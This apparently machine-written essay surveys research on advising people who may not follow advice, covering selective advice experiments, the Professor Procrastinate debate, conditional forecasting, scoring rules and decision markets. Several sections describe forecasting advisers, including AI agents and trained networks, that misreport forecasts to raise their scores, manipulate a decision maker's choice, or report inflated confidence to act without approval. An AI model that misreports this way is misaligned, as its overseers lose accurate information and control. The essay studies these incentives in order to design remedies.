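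The researchers tested this on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. One simulated player chased stars and the other avoided walls. Both followed most advice with probability 0.9, but advice to climb steeply with probability 0.7. The map had a stretch of stars, then a stretch of walls, then a stretch with both. With β = 0.3, the adviser learned where each player was weak. It spoke to the star-chaser almost only in the last two stretches, and to the wall-avoider almost only in the first and last. But these players were programs with fixed habits and a fixed θ, so the test could not show how people react to an adviser that speaks only occasionally.

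Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested that on 1,096 people recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of 50 real criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to break the terms of pretrial release. An algorithm also estimated this risk. In data from an earlier experiment, participants' first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66 per cent of cases, so there was often nothing to gain from showing them the algorithm's estimate.

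The researchers trained a second program on 6,250 earlier human estimates to identify when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth. In the new experiment, this program received each participant's first estimate and determined whether to reveal the algorithm's figure. Participants who saw the figure could revise their estimate. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates. The last column shows how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the algorithm's.

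| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Average movement towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | not applicable |
| At random times | 0.755 | 77% |
| Always | 0.770 | 32% |
| When the program judged it useful | 0.781 | 81% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 79% |

The program revealed the estimate in 37 per cent of cases, and its choice to reveal or withhold it was right 74 per cent of the time. Its group did slightly better than the group that always saw the estimate, and the difference was statistically significant. The last row is an upper limit that no real program could reach, because it relies on knowing what each defendant later did. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

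People responded much more strongly to advice that they received less often. People who saw the estimate at random times also moved 77 per cent of the way towards it, so good timing cannot be the whole explanation. Some people in that group received less advice than others by chance, and each piece influenced them more (a correlation of −0.29). Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect". They suspect that people get used to frequent advice and value rare advice more, but their experiment does not establish the cause.

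Constant advice also changed how people made their own first estimates. Participants who never saw the algorithm's figure gave a risk of zero in 10.5 per cent of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave zero, and people who always saw its figure almost stopped giving zero. Those who saw it only in selected cases still gave zero 11 per cent of the time.

Selective advice was worse at identifying defendants who broke their terms. When the researchers treated any estimate above 0.3 as "high risk", the selectively advised group missed 51 per cent of these defendants, compared with 42 per cent in the group that always received advice. But it wrongly labelled 23 per cent of defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38 per cent in the other group. The participants were not judges, and judges may respond differently to a rare warning about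 a case they are responsible for.

### Advice chosen for its chance of acceptance

A further reason to stay silent is that disagreement takes up an expert's time. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes an adviser that takes this into account. It first learns how likely a particular expert is to accept contradictory advice, given the expert's own confidence and the AI's reported confidence. It then gives advice only if the expected benefit outweighs the time taken.

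For a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad, the rule simplifies to

p × (2q − 1) > α,

where p is the chance that the expert accepts the advice, q is the chance that the advice is right, and α is the cost of a disagreement measured in wrong decisions. If ten disagreements cost as much as one wrong decision, α is 0.1. Advice that is 70 per cent likely to be right is then worth giving only to an expert who has more than a 25 per cent chance of accepting it.

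In one simulation, a doctor diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women, but was equally confident about both. Most patients were men, but 65 per cent of the adviser's advice was about women. The doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept the adviser's advice on women as that of a conventional system trained only for accuracy. The conventional system also interrupted the doctor more often and did more harm than good. The experts in these tests were simulated too, although the rules for how they accept advice came from experiments with people.

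Wolczynski and colleagues criticise Grand-Clément and Pauphilet for treating acceptance in a given state as independent of the advice. This is true of the main model, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a version in which θ depends on the recommended action, since a doctor may accept a small change in dose more readily than a large one. θ does not depend on how confident the adviser sounds in either version. Wolczynski and colleagues, however, consider only separate decisions, so their adviser cannot account for a doctor who starts an unfamiliar treatment and then abandons it.

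### Estimating an adherence level that moves

All these methods need an estimate of how people respond, and θ is hard to measure. When the recommendation matches the person's habit, nobody can tell whether the person followed it. Even when the two differ, the adviser needs to know how often people would have taken the recommended action without the advice. Suppose that 65 per cent of students study after being advised to. If 30 per cent would have studied anyway, θ is (0.65 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.5, but if half would have, it is only 0.3.

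Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reply that a reliable lower bound on θ is enough, because if θ lies somewhere in a range, the recommendation with the best worst case is the one designed for the lowest value in the range. They also show how to allow for uncertainty about the baseline. But this method makes the adviser cautious. If it knows only that θ is at least 0.5, it would never recommend the new treatment in the five-state example, even to a doctor who follows 95 per cent of advice and would gain slightly from it.

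A θ that changes in response to the advice is harder to handle. The scarcity effect implies that every extra recommendation may weaken the next one, and pilots who receive many unnecessary warnings have reason to take later ones less seriously. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet considered making θ depend on the recommended policy but expect this would make complex problems unsolvable in practice. They also point out that people disobey for many reasons, so a formula for how trust changes could easily be wrong. They suggest re-estimating θ as new records arrive, which would let an adviser react to a loss of trust but not predict that its next recommendation will cause one.

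An adviser can also try to raise θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite experiments in which people used an algorithm more willingly when they could adjust its output, and others that tested simple "tips" requiring only small changes to current practice. The return from well-chosen advice never falls as θ rises, so an adviser can try to raise θ and still adjust the advice to it. But designers who simplify their recommendations often then assume that people will follow them perfectly, which brings back the original problem.

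### Whether adjusted advice is candid

Advice that allows for disobedience can mislead its recipient. Suppose that a machine will break down in two weeks. A repair next week costs 2, a repair this week costs 3 because it comes earlier than necessary, and a breakdown costs 20. An obedient owner should wait until next week. An owner who follows only half of all advice to repair, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected cost of 11 if the adviser waits until next week to recommend the repair. The expected cost falls to 7 if the adviser recommends it now and again next week if necessary. "Repair it now" is therefore the better recommendation for any owner with θ below about 0.94. But the owner may wrongly conclude that the machine cannot wait a week, and may trust the adviser less on finding out.

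Noti and Chen train one program only to estimate risk accurately and another only to decide when to show people those estimates. Training therefore does not reward the first program for distorting its estimates to influence people. The second program can still influence them by selecting which estimates they see.

Wolczynski and colleagues go further and have their adviser learn advice that is "inherently convincing" to the expert. The confidence it reports is the share of past cases in which the rule behind the advice was correct. But a rule that is usually right can be wrong in most of the cases where a competent doctor disagrees with it. In a simulation that weighted a missed case of heart disease three times as heavily as a false alarm, the adviser reported an average confidence of 87 per cent when it contradicted the doctor, but was right only 35 per cent of the time. The advice still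 reduced the weighted total of errors because it caught many missed cases, though it increased the number of errors by 18 per cent. The conventional system was no better calibrated. It reported 96 per cent confidence and was right 34 per cent of the time.

The adviser could instead explain its reasoning. It could tell the owner that next week would be cheaper, but that it recommends this week because the owner tends to put repairs off. The message would be true, but the owner may respond to it differently, so the adviser would need a new estimate of θ. Explaining the whole plan could also change how people comply. A doctor who hears why the new treatment needs a different second step might commit to both steps or to neither, in which case the best advice would again be the plan that is best when followed exactly. Philosophers dispute whether advice should allow for expected failure at all.

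## Professor Procrastinate and advice to someone who will not follow through

Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and nobody will review the book, which is the worst result. If he declines, someone less suitable will write the review. Should he accept?

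*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made the case famous. Procrastinate does harm by following only half of a good plan, like the doctor in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model who starts an unfamiliar treatment and then returns to old habits. Operations researchers assign a probability to the person completing the second half. Philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate when the person could easily carry out the whole plan and has no excuse for failing.

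Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 4, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If Procrastinate would write the review with probability p after accepting, then accepting is worth 10p on average, which is more than declining when p is above 0.4. A professor who finishes one review in five can expect only 2 from accepting, and does better by declining. In the philosophers' version, p is zero because Procrastinate would not write the review, even though he could.

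### What he would do and what he could do

Actualists judge an option by what the person would do afterwards. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 4, so Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists judge an option by the best course of action it could be part of. The best course, worth 10, starts with accepting, so he ought to accept.

The best argument for actualism is that possibilists recommend foreseeable disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees to read it and doesn't, the student will get no job offers and commit suicide. Possibilists still think Procrastinate ought to agree, because he could agree and then read the paper. Christopher Woodard makes a similar point about self-interest. Someone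 who would be too afraid of flying to board the plane seems foolish to buy a ticket, even if taking the trip would be best for them.

The best argument for possibilism is that a vice shouldn't cancel a duty. A conscientious colleague with the same invitation ought to accept it, and Procrastinate appears to escape this obligation only because he is lazy. Possibilists can also keep the simple logical principle that anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them, so if Procrastinate ought to accept and write, he ought to accept.

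Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, gave up that principle. They held that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but they argued that he can still meet all his obligations. He ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that reason would no longer hold, so he would have no obligation to say no.

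In *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, Chappell (2009) objects that this defence fails when writing is merely unlikely. Suppose Procrastinate has a 10 per cent chance of writing, accepts, and does write. He was still likely to fail when he answered the invitation, so the reason for saying no remains. Chappell, also an actualist, concludes that Procrastinate simply ought to say no. If he accepts and then writes, he has failed to do what he ought, though the result is welcome.

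Actualists have a partial reply to the charge that they excuse vice. In an example Chappell discusses with the philosopher Douglas Portmore, Tony will beat his son later unless he lets off steam now by slapping Valerie. Actualists seem to be telling Tony to slap her. *Portmore on Possibilism* (Chappell, 2009) answers that Tony should first consider everything he can do now. If he can decide to change, and that decision would protect both his son and Valerie, he ought to make it. Chappell recommends the slap only if nothing else Tony can do now would work better.

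Possibilists can be too lenient as well. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who ought to give money to charity tomorrow. He could give whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he would actually give only if he read Singer. Possibilists must allow him to play video games, because he could still give afterwards, while actualists tell him to read.

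### What he can ensure now

Tony's case suggests a middle position, called securitism, on which what a person ought to do depends on what he can now ensure. Imagine two versions of Procrastinate. The first would write the review if he firmly resolved today to do so, but he is about to accept without resolving to write it. The second would put the work off no matter what he resolved today. Securitism implies that the first should accept and resolve to write the review, and that the second should decline. The simplest form of actualism implies that both should decline, because it takes the first professor's lack of resolve as given.

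In 1978, Holly Goldman published an early version of the Procrastinate case and, in the same paper, showed why an adviser should not take a person's present choices as given. In her example, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes without accelerating. Changing lanes there is illegal and will disrupt traffic. Given that she is changing lanes, she should accelerate, because this will disrupt traffic less. Given that she is not accelerating, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she will hit the back of the truck. Goldman's solution was to compare complete combinations of lane and speed, the best of which is to stay in lane and not accelerate.

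Possibilists object that securitists still excuse the second professor for being worse than the first. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman defend another compromise, "hybridism", which uses two senses of "ought". Procrastinate ought to accept and write in the sense that matters for blame, but in the practical sense he ought to decline, given how he would behave. Timmerman explains in a short introduction that it can be true, in the practical sense, that someone ought to do wrong now to avoid doing something worse later. Hybridists can therefore tell Procrastinate to decline without excusing him, but they have to persuade their critics that the practical "ought" is a second kind of obligation and not just a way of limiting the damage.

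Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, try to use only one "ought" by dropping the assumption that there is already a fact about what someone would freely do later. In their view there is only a probability, so what a person ought to do depends on the risks and the stakes. In their example, Stella can cure a patient with two injections but might not give the second. It seems wrong for her to start if the first injection alone would kill a patient who could otherwise live with the illness, but wrong not to start if the patient will die tomorrow without treatment.

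The same calculation as for the book review explains the difference. Suppose a cure is worth 10, living with the illness 8, and death from the first injection −90. Stella should then start only if she is more than 98 per cent likely to finish. Now suppose the patient will die tomorrow without treatment, and that death tomorrow is worth 1 and death today 0. She should then start if she is more than 10 per cent likely to finish. Possibilist and actualist intuitions may both be reasonable responses to different stakes. But the calculation does not address the possibilist's complaint that Stella could simply give both injections.

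### What a friend should tell him

Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend what to do. The friend knows he will not write the review, so it seems she should tell him to decline. Critics of possibilism conclude from this that he ought to decline.

According to the encyclopedia, Fred Feldman and Erik Carlson reject this step because the friend also ought to do the best she can. Procrastinate will not write, whatever she says, so the best she can do is get him to decline. She therefore ought to tell him to decline, even though he ought to accept. Feldman accepts that the best advice is sometimes false. He imagines that hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told. An adult should obviously not tell him to turn right.

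The example shows that useful advice can be false, but the child is a poor model for Procrastinate. The adult says "left" hoping that the child will go right, whereas Procrastinate's friend says "decline" hoping that he will decline. Chappell therefore asks what a well-informed person who wished everyone well would want Procrastinate to do, rather than what the friend should say. Such a person would be exasperated to see him accept.

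In the draft that Chappell was criticising, Portmore argued that advisers and the people they advise can have different obligations because they control different things. Procrastinate can control whether he writes, but his friend can't. Chappell answers that Procrastinate can control this only later, and he has to reply to the invitation today. Much of the dispute is about whether a choice that Procrastinate will face next month is already within his control.

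The friend may also have some control over whether Procrastinate writes the review, though Feldman assumes that nothing she says will get it written. Suppose instead that he has a 20 per cent chance of writing it, and that weekly meetings with her would raise the chance to 50 per cent but reduce the value of accepting by 0.5. Accepting with the meetings is then worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, which is better than declining. A friend who treated the 20 per cent as fixed would tell him to decline, without offering the meetings.

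### Whether he may believe the forecast

A friend who says "decline, because you won't write" is asking Procrastinate to accept a prediction about his own free choice. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates what can be wrong with this through a man who receives a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. He does not think he should, and he is not announcing a plan. He talks about his own conduct as if he could only guess at it.

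The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that "deliberation crowds out prediction". White thinks this is right about the choice a person is currently making. The chance that Procrastinate will accept gives him no reason to accept or decline, because that is what he is deciding. But the chance that he will write next month can give him a reason, because today's decision does not settle whether he will.

Berislav Marušić goes further, arguing that if writing the review is up to Procrastinate, he should decide whether to write it by considering the reasons for writing it. Marušić thinks Procrastinate evades this decision if he consults the evidence about himself instead. On this view, a friend could expect Procrastinate to fail, but Procrastinate would have to avoid expecting it himself.

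White replies that people can predict their own failures and still take full responsibility for them. Someone who always ends up saying something cruel to their mother on the phone might email her on Mother's Day instead. They can admit that no resolution to be kind would last, and also that the cruelty would be their own fault. White adds that an attempt can be worth making even when it is likely to fail. A criminal who will probably walk out of the police station without confessing may still have good reason to go in, because confessing matters so much.

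*Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper by Hieronymi (2026), argues that people can believe a forecast of their own choice and still make the choice. Suppose a close friend tells you confidently that you will adopt a child. You can believe this before deciding, then gradually come to see the reasons for adopting and decide to do it. Procrastinate's difficulty is that he expects to make a choice he thinks is wrong. Hieronymi thinks he should first look for a way to make himself write, such as a bet on finishing the review. If he can't find one, she thinks he would do better to decline than just to resolve harder, which would be irresponsible.

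White adds that people may use such a forecast to justify the second-best course only if their reason for taking it is not also a reason against the best one. Sparing a mother's feelings can justify emailing her instead of calling, because a kind phone call would spare them too. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, reasons that he will betray a friend's secret eventually, so he may as well reveal it now, when it will make him popular. White's rule excludes this reason because Pierre would have to give up the popularity to keep the secret.

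White's rule can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose 3 of the 4 points for declining come from a favour that the author's rival has promised him for declining, and only 1 comes from the substitute's review. If Procrastinate has a 20 per cent chance of writing, accepting has an expected value of 2 points, so a simple comparison of expected values favours declining. The rule excludes the favour, which leaves 1 point for declining, so Procrastinate should accept. A friend who follows the rule has to ask why declining looks attractive as well as how likely Procrastinate is to write.

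### "If you will not write, decline"

The friend could say "accept and write". This is the best plan, but Procrastinate will accept and then not write, which is the worst result. She could say "decline", which avoids that result but may sound like permission to be lazy. Or she could say "accept and write, but if you will not write, decline".

Many possibilists can agree with the last version. Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman distinguish what people ought to do unconditionally from what they ought to do given that they will not do the best thing. Michael McKinsey ranks obligations similarly. The encyclopedia illustrates his view with Ben, who can press no button or one of three, which kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the third, he violates a primary obligation to press none, a secondary obligation to press the first, and a third-level obligation to press the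 second. On this ranking, Procrastinate's primary obligation is to accept and write, and his secondary obligation is to decline.

The disagreement returns when Procrastinate admits that he won't write. An actualist tells him that he therefore ought to decline. A possibilist resists this conclusion as long as Procrastinate can still write, because otherwise he could escape a duty by planning to neglect it. The conditional advice gives him a reason to accept and a reason to decline, but he has to give the editor one answer. If he asks the friend which reason to act on, she has to decide whether to treat his future choice as fixed.

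Conditional advice also leaves Procrastinate to predict whether he will write, and he may predict badly. If he thinks his chance of writing is 80 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, he will decide that "if you will not write, decline" doesn't apply to him, and accept. His expected payoff is then 2, compared with 4 for declining. The friend would help him more by telling him that he has finished only one of his last five reviews, and that he should accept only if his chance of finishing this one is better than 40 per cent.

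## A separate forecast for each action

An adviser can avoid predicting what someone will do by forecasting the result of every action open to them. Professor Procrastinate's friend could give one forecast for accepting and another for declining, and leave the choice to the professor. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution without predicting which one governments will bring about. The tool AI that Karnofsky described would forecast the results of any plan.

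As in the exam example, the adviser does not need to know the response policy or what the decision maker values. A counterfactual oracle's forecast is roughly one entry in such a list, the one for carrying on without an answer.

### When correct forecasts exist

In October 2025, Boeken and colleagues proved when an adviser can be sure that correct conditional forecasts exist. Write A for the action, Y for the outcome and F for the whole set of forecasts. The forecast for action a is correct if it equals P(Y | A = a, do(F)), the distribution of outcomes when the decision maker has heard F and takes action a. Correct forecasts are certain to exist under two conditions:

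- The forecasts affect the outcome only through the action.
- The action and the outcome have no hidden cause in common.

P(Y | A, do(F)) then equals P(Y | A), which does not depend on F, so the adviser can announce that probability for each action without changing it. If the adviser knows only which variables affect which, no weaker condition guarantees this.

In their example, an adviser announces a single probability f that an epidemic will infect many people. If f is above 1/2, the government imposes social distancing, which prevents mass infection. If f is 1/2 or less, the government does nothing and many people are infected. The true probability is therefore 0 when f is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so no value of f is correct.

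Now suppose that the adviser gives two forecasts, that many infections are certain without distancing and that they are impossible with it. The government imposes distancing because the forecast with distancing is lower, and few infections follow. Both forecasts are correct, although events test only the one for distancing. During the second wave of COVID-19, forecasters in Germany and Poland instead gave single forecasts, but only for periods so short that new restrictions would hardly affect the numbers.

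Many ordinary records fail the condition about hidden causes. In the school where only keen students studied, keenness affected both who studied and who passed. If the school published its past pass rates as conditional forecasts and everyone then started to study, the forecast for studying would become false.

### The forecast that nobody can check

Even when correct forecasts exist, an adviser that maximizes its score may not give them. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells. A company can launch one of two products, the first with a 0.5 probability of success and the second with a 0.25 probability. The company launches whichever has the higher forecast, then pays the adviser by the log score for that product.

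An honest adviser reports 0.5 and 0.25. The company launches the first product, and the adviser's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If the adviser instead reports 0.2 for the first product, the company launches the second, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie halves the company's chance of success and raises the adviser's score, because a probable failure is easier to predict than an even chance. Nobody discovers the lie, because the company never launches the first product and so never tests the forecast for it. The adviser in the exam example also relied on an untested forecast when it reported a false 0.3 for not studying.

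Othman and Sandholm proved that if a company always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that a single adviser's forecasts lead it to the action that is best. A symmetric rule rewards accuracy in the same way whichever outcome occurs. Such rules are attractive because the company can use them without putting a value on every possible outcome.

Hudson gives a medical case with higher stakes. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, extra care would lower the risk from 90 to 20 per cent. An adviser that makes a single forecast and maximises its score reports exactly 70 per cent, so these patients get no extra care and 90 per cent die. An adviser that gives conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, can still improve its score by misleading the doctors. Under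 the Brier score, honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected score of −0.16. If the adviser reports 90 per cent without extra care and 95 per cent with it, the doctors withhold the care and the expected score rises to −0.09.

In both examples the adviser lies only about the action that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that an adviser may also gain by misreporting the forecast that people do check, if the forecasts can affect the choice at all. Suppose that a firm replaces its old product with a riskier new one only if the adviser gives the new one at least a 0.2 chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 for the old product and 0.1 for the new. If the adviser forecasts honestly, the firm keeps the old product and the adviser's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the adviser reports 0.2 for the new product, the firm launches it and the expected score rises to −0.10, even though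 the forecast is twice the true figure.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) finds the same conflict in AI agents that report their confidence. If an agent gains from acting, and its report determines whether it may act without approval, the incentive to score well for accuracy competes with the incentive to report whatever confidence lets it act. Scoring every task does not remove the conflict.

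### Choosing at random

An adviser has a reason to be honest about every action if the decision maker might take any of them. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how to set the payments. The decision maker hears the forecasts, gives each action some probability R(a) above zero, and draws one. The adviser then receives

S(forecast for a, outcome) / R(a).

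Dividing by the probability of drawing each action cancels that probability in the expectation, so the expected payment is the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, as if the company had taken every one. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest report has an expected payment of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Reporting 0.2 for the better product lowers it to −1.479, whatever probabilities the company uses to draw a product.

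Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. They have no reason to neglect any question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those it was less likely to mark.

A company that launches the better-looking product nine times in ten will succeed with probability 0.475 instead of 0.5. Making the worse choice less often reduces this loss but makes the payments more extreme. If the company makes that choice with probability one in a thousand, the adviser's score for it is multiplied by a thousand.

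If the decision maker will never take a particular action, no payment scheme can always reward honest forecasts of its results. Suppose two advisers disagree only about that action's results. They expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report is best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

Hudson doubts that people could keep to such a scheme when some actions are disastrous. A government might promise to do something terrible with a tiny probability, but few people would expect it to follow through if that action were selected. Developers who train an AI this way also need enough examples of the rare actions, so smaller probabilities require more training data.

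Boeken and colleagues offer a method that does not require random choice. Part of the Brier score depends on how uncertain the outcome is, which gives an adviser a reason to favour predictable actions. If many outcomes follow from the same forecast, the decision maker can estimate that part and remove it from the score. An honest adviser then expects the same score from both products. Lying about which product is better no longer earns a reward, but it isn't penalised either. The method also needs at least two outcomes for every action taken, which a hospital can collect from its patients but a government facing one epidemic cannot.

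### Paying the adviser by results

A company could instead give its adviser shares. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends an action and earns more when the decision maker does well. An adviser with a 1 per cent share of the profits wants the company to launch the better product, even if its sales are hard to predict.

The payments can also reveal how good the adviser thinks the action is. Suppose that a success is worth y = 1 to the company and a failure y = 0. The adviser recommends a product, reports its expected value f and receives

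f × y − f²/2.

If the true expected value is q, the adviser expects fq − f²/2 from reporting f. This is highest at f = q, where it equals q²/2. The maximum is 0.125 for the better product and about 0.031 for the worse one, so the adviser recommends the better product and reports 0.5. The formula is equivalent to selling the adviser shares at a rising price. The adviser buys until the next share costs more than it expects the share to be worth, so the number it buys shows the value it expects.

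Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments of this kind can extract almost nothing else from the adviser. If the payments must always give it a reason to recommend the best action, they can't also give it a strict incentive to report truthfully the spread of possible results or the probability of any particular one. For example, a certain profit of $50 million and an even chance of $100 million or nothing have the same expected value, so the adviser gains nothing by telling the company which it faces. Any extra reward for predicting such details could lead the adviser to recommend whichever action is easiest to predict.

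Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem for a decision maker who knows a minimum amount by which the actions differ in value. The adviser receives the decision maker's utility plus a bonus for accuracy that is smaller than this minimum. In the example, the two products differ by 0.25, so a bonus of at most 0.2 could never make up for recommending the worse one. The bonus gives the adviser a reason to forecast every detail of the recommended action correctly. If the gap is smaller than the decision maker thinks, the bonus can outweigh it and the original problem returns.

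Hudson's main objection is that people find it hard to say what they value, especially when they must specify it for a powerful AI. People could instead wait and judge only the outcome that occurs, which is easier than ranking every possibility in advance. But an adviser rewarded according to that judgment has a reason to influence it. Hudson points out that some outcomes change what the decision maker wants, or their ability to report it.

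If the company has several advisers, it also has to prevent anyone from betting against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that advisers must not be able to sell shares they do not own, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an action that is likely to fail.

### Two advisers who compete

Hudson's own remedy keeps a score that depends only on accuracy, but has two advisers compete for it. Each receives the score for its own forecast of the chosen action minus the score for the other's:

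S₁ = s(adviser 1's forecast) − s(adviser 2's forecast).

Adviser 2 receives the opposite, so their rewards always add up to zero. When the advisers disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the more optimistic forecast. Choosing an action with unpredictable results now lowers both terms equally, so neither adviser gains by avoiding it.

The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. It looks for an equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither adviser can improve on by changing its own. An adviser that tells the truth about every action never expects less than zero, because under a proper scoring rule no forecast can be expected to beat the truth. Since the payments add up to zero, both advisers must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. Any pair of lies that leads to the wrong decision gives one of them a way to earn more:

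- Suppose both report 0.2 for the better product, so that the company launches the worse one. Either adviser can switch to 0.5. The company believes the higher figure and launches the better product, and the adviser that switched expects −0.693 + 0.916 = 0.223.
- Suppose both report 0.6 for the worse product, and the company launches it. Either adviser can switch to the true 0.25. The company still believes the other's 0.6, so its decision doesn't change, and the adviser that switched expects −0.562 + 0.815 = 0.253.

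If only one adviser exaggerates, it expects to lose to the honest one and would do better to tell the truth. So in every equilibrium, the company launches the better product and both forecasts for it are correct. Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule can achieve this unless it makes the advisers compete in this way, so developers are unlikely to get honest forecasts by accident.

The forecasts for other actions can still be wrong, within limits. If one adviser's forecast for the worse product is bad enough, the other can exaggerate that product's chances to get it launched and still win on accuracy. This threat keeps forecasts for the worse product between about 0.08 and 0.5 with the log score, but allows anything from 0 to 0.5 with the Brier score. A student who wants to know how much studying would help needs accurate forecasts for both studying and not studying, so these limits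 may be too wide.

The assumption that both advisers know the truth is harder to defend. Suppose the company averages the two forecasts, which works just as well as believing the more optimistic one when both advisers are fully informed. Suppose also that one adviser knows nothing and always reports 0.5. If the informed adviser is honest, the company launches the better product and both advisers score zero. If it instead reports 0.2 for the better product, that product averages 0.35 and the worse one averages 0.375. The company then launches the worse product, and the informed adviser expects to score 0.131, exactly what a lone adviser gained by lying.

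Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the networks learn during training how their forecasts affected the choice. In one version, a network trained against an exact copy of itself. In another, it trained against a copy with different parts randomly switched off, so the two forecasts differed, as they might if the advisers had different information.

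Networks trained without competition became the most accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competing networks kept getting more accurate about both the chosen action and all actions, and the decision maker did better. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had learned to manipulate the choice. Training against the randomly altered copy reduced this behaviour faster and further than only removing the reward for it.

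The simulated decision maker had some chance of choosing every action, so the main experiment did not test the case where people always take the best-looking action. Hudson reports similar results when the decision maker could choose only from the better half of the actions. The networks were still far simpler than an adviser that might work out how to influence a person.

### Markets that decide

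Traders can also compete to make conditional forecasts. In one kind of prediction market, traders take turns changing a public forecast, and each earns the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that a decision maker could open one such market for each action, act on the final forecasts and cancel the markets for the other actions. People call the use of prediction markets to make decisions "futarchy". *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) suggests that futarchy might lead to better decisions than voting, but notes that somebody must first choose the goals and decide how to measure them.

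Cancelling markets brings back the incentive problem. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also falsely claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls using markets like these for real decisions "a hard problem".

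A second problem remains even if every trader is honest. Hanson has suggested having traders forecast a company's share price if the board fires the chief executive and if it doesn't. Suppose the company has a 20 per cent chance of being in serious trouble, and only the board knows whether it is. If the chief executive stays, the shares will be worth 100 if the company is sound and 50 if it is in trouble. Firing the chief executive adds 5 in either case. If traders expect the board to do so only when the company is in trouble, they will forecast a price of 55 with a firing and 100 without one. Firing the chief executive would then appear to lower the share price by 45, although it would actually raise it by 5.

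The prices are correct conditional probabilities, expressed in money. They reflect what the board should believe about the company after learning that it fired the chief executive, not the effect of firing. The company's hidden trouble affects both the decision and the share price, so the example violates the second of Boeken and colleagues' conditions.

The argument became prominent in June 2025, when the blogger Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Dynomight compares conditional markets to studies of vitamin D. People with high levels of vitamin D die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A trader should therefore expect people with high levels to live longer even if vitamin D does nothing. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the same argument in 2015 about an imagined presidential election. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground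 for a long-standing debate*, the dispute then moved to Manifold, a prediction market site.

In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says that he and others had already pointed out a solution, which is to use prices conditional on decisions made at random. Suppose the board decides one case in twenty by coin flip, and traders' bets count only in those cases. With a coin flip, a chief executive is no more likely to be fired at a troubled company than at a sound one. The price is then 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 55 = 95 if the chief executive is fired and 90 if not, and the difference of 5 is the true effect.

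Hanson is right that random choice works, but "minor" understates the burden on the board, which must sometimes fire or keep a chief executive on a coin flip. Nineteen bets in twenty are also refunded, so traders have less reason to do careful research. Still, random choice solves both problems with decision markets, since it also gives traders a reason to be honest about every action.

The bias would also disappear if the traders knew everything that affected the board's decision. A decision maker who expects to learn something privately could ask for a forecast for each combination of action and discovery. Similarly, in Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the adviser recommends an action for each thing the decision maker might learn. The board in the example would need forecasts only for a sound company and a troubled one, but few boards could list everything that might change their minds.

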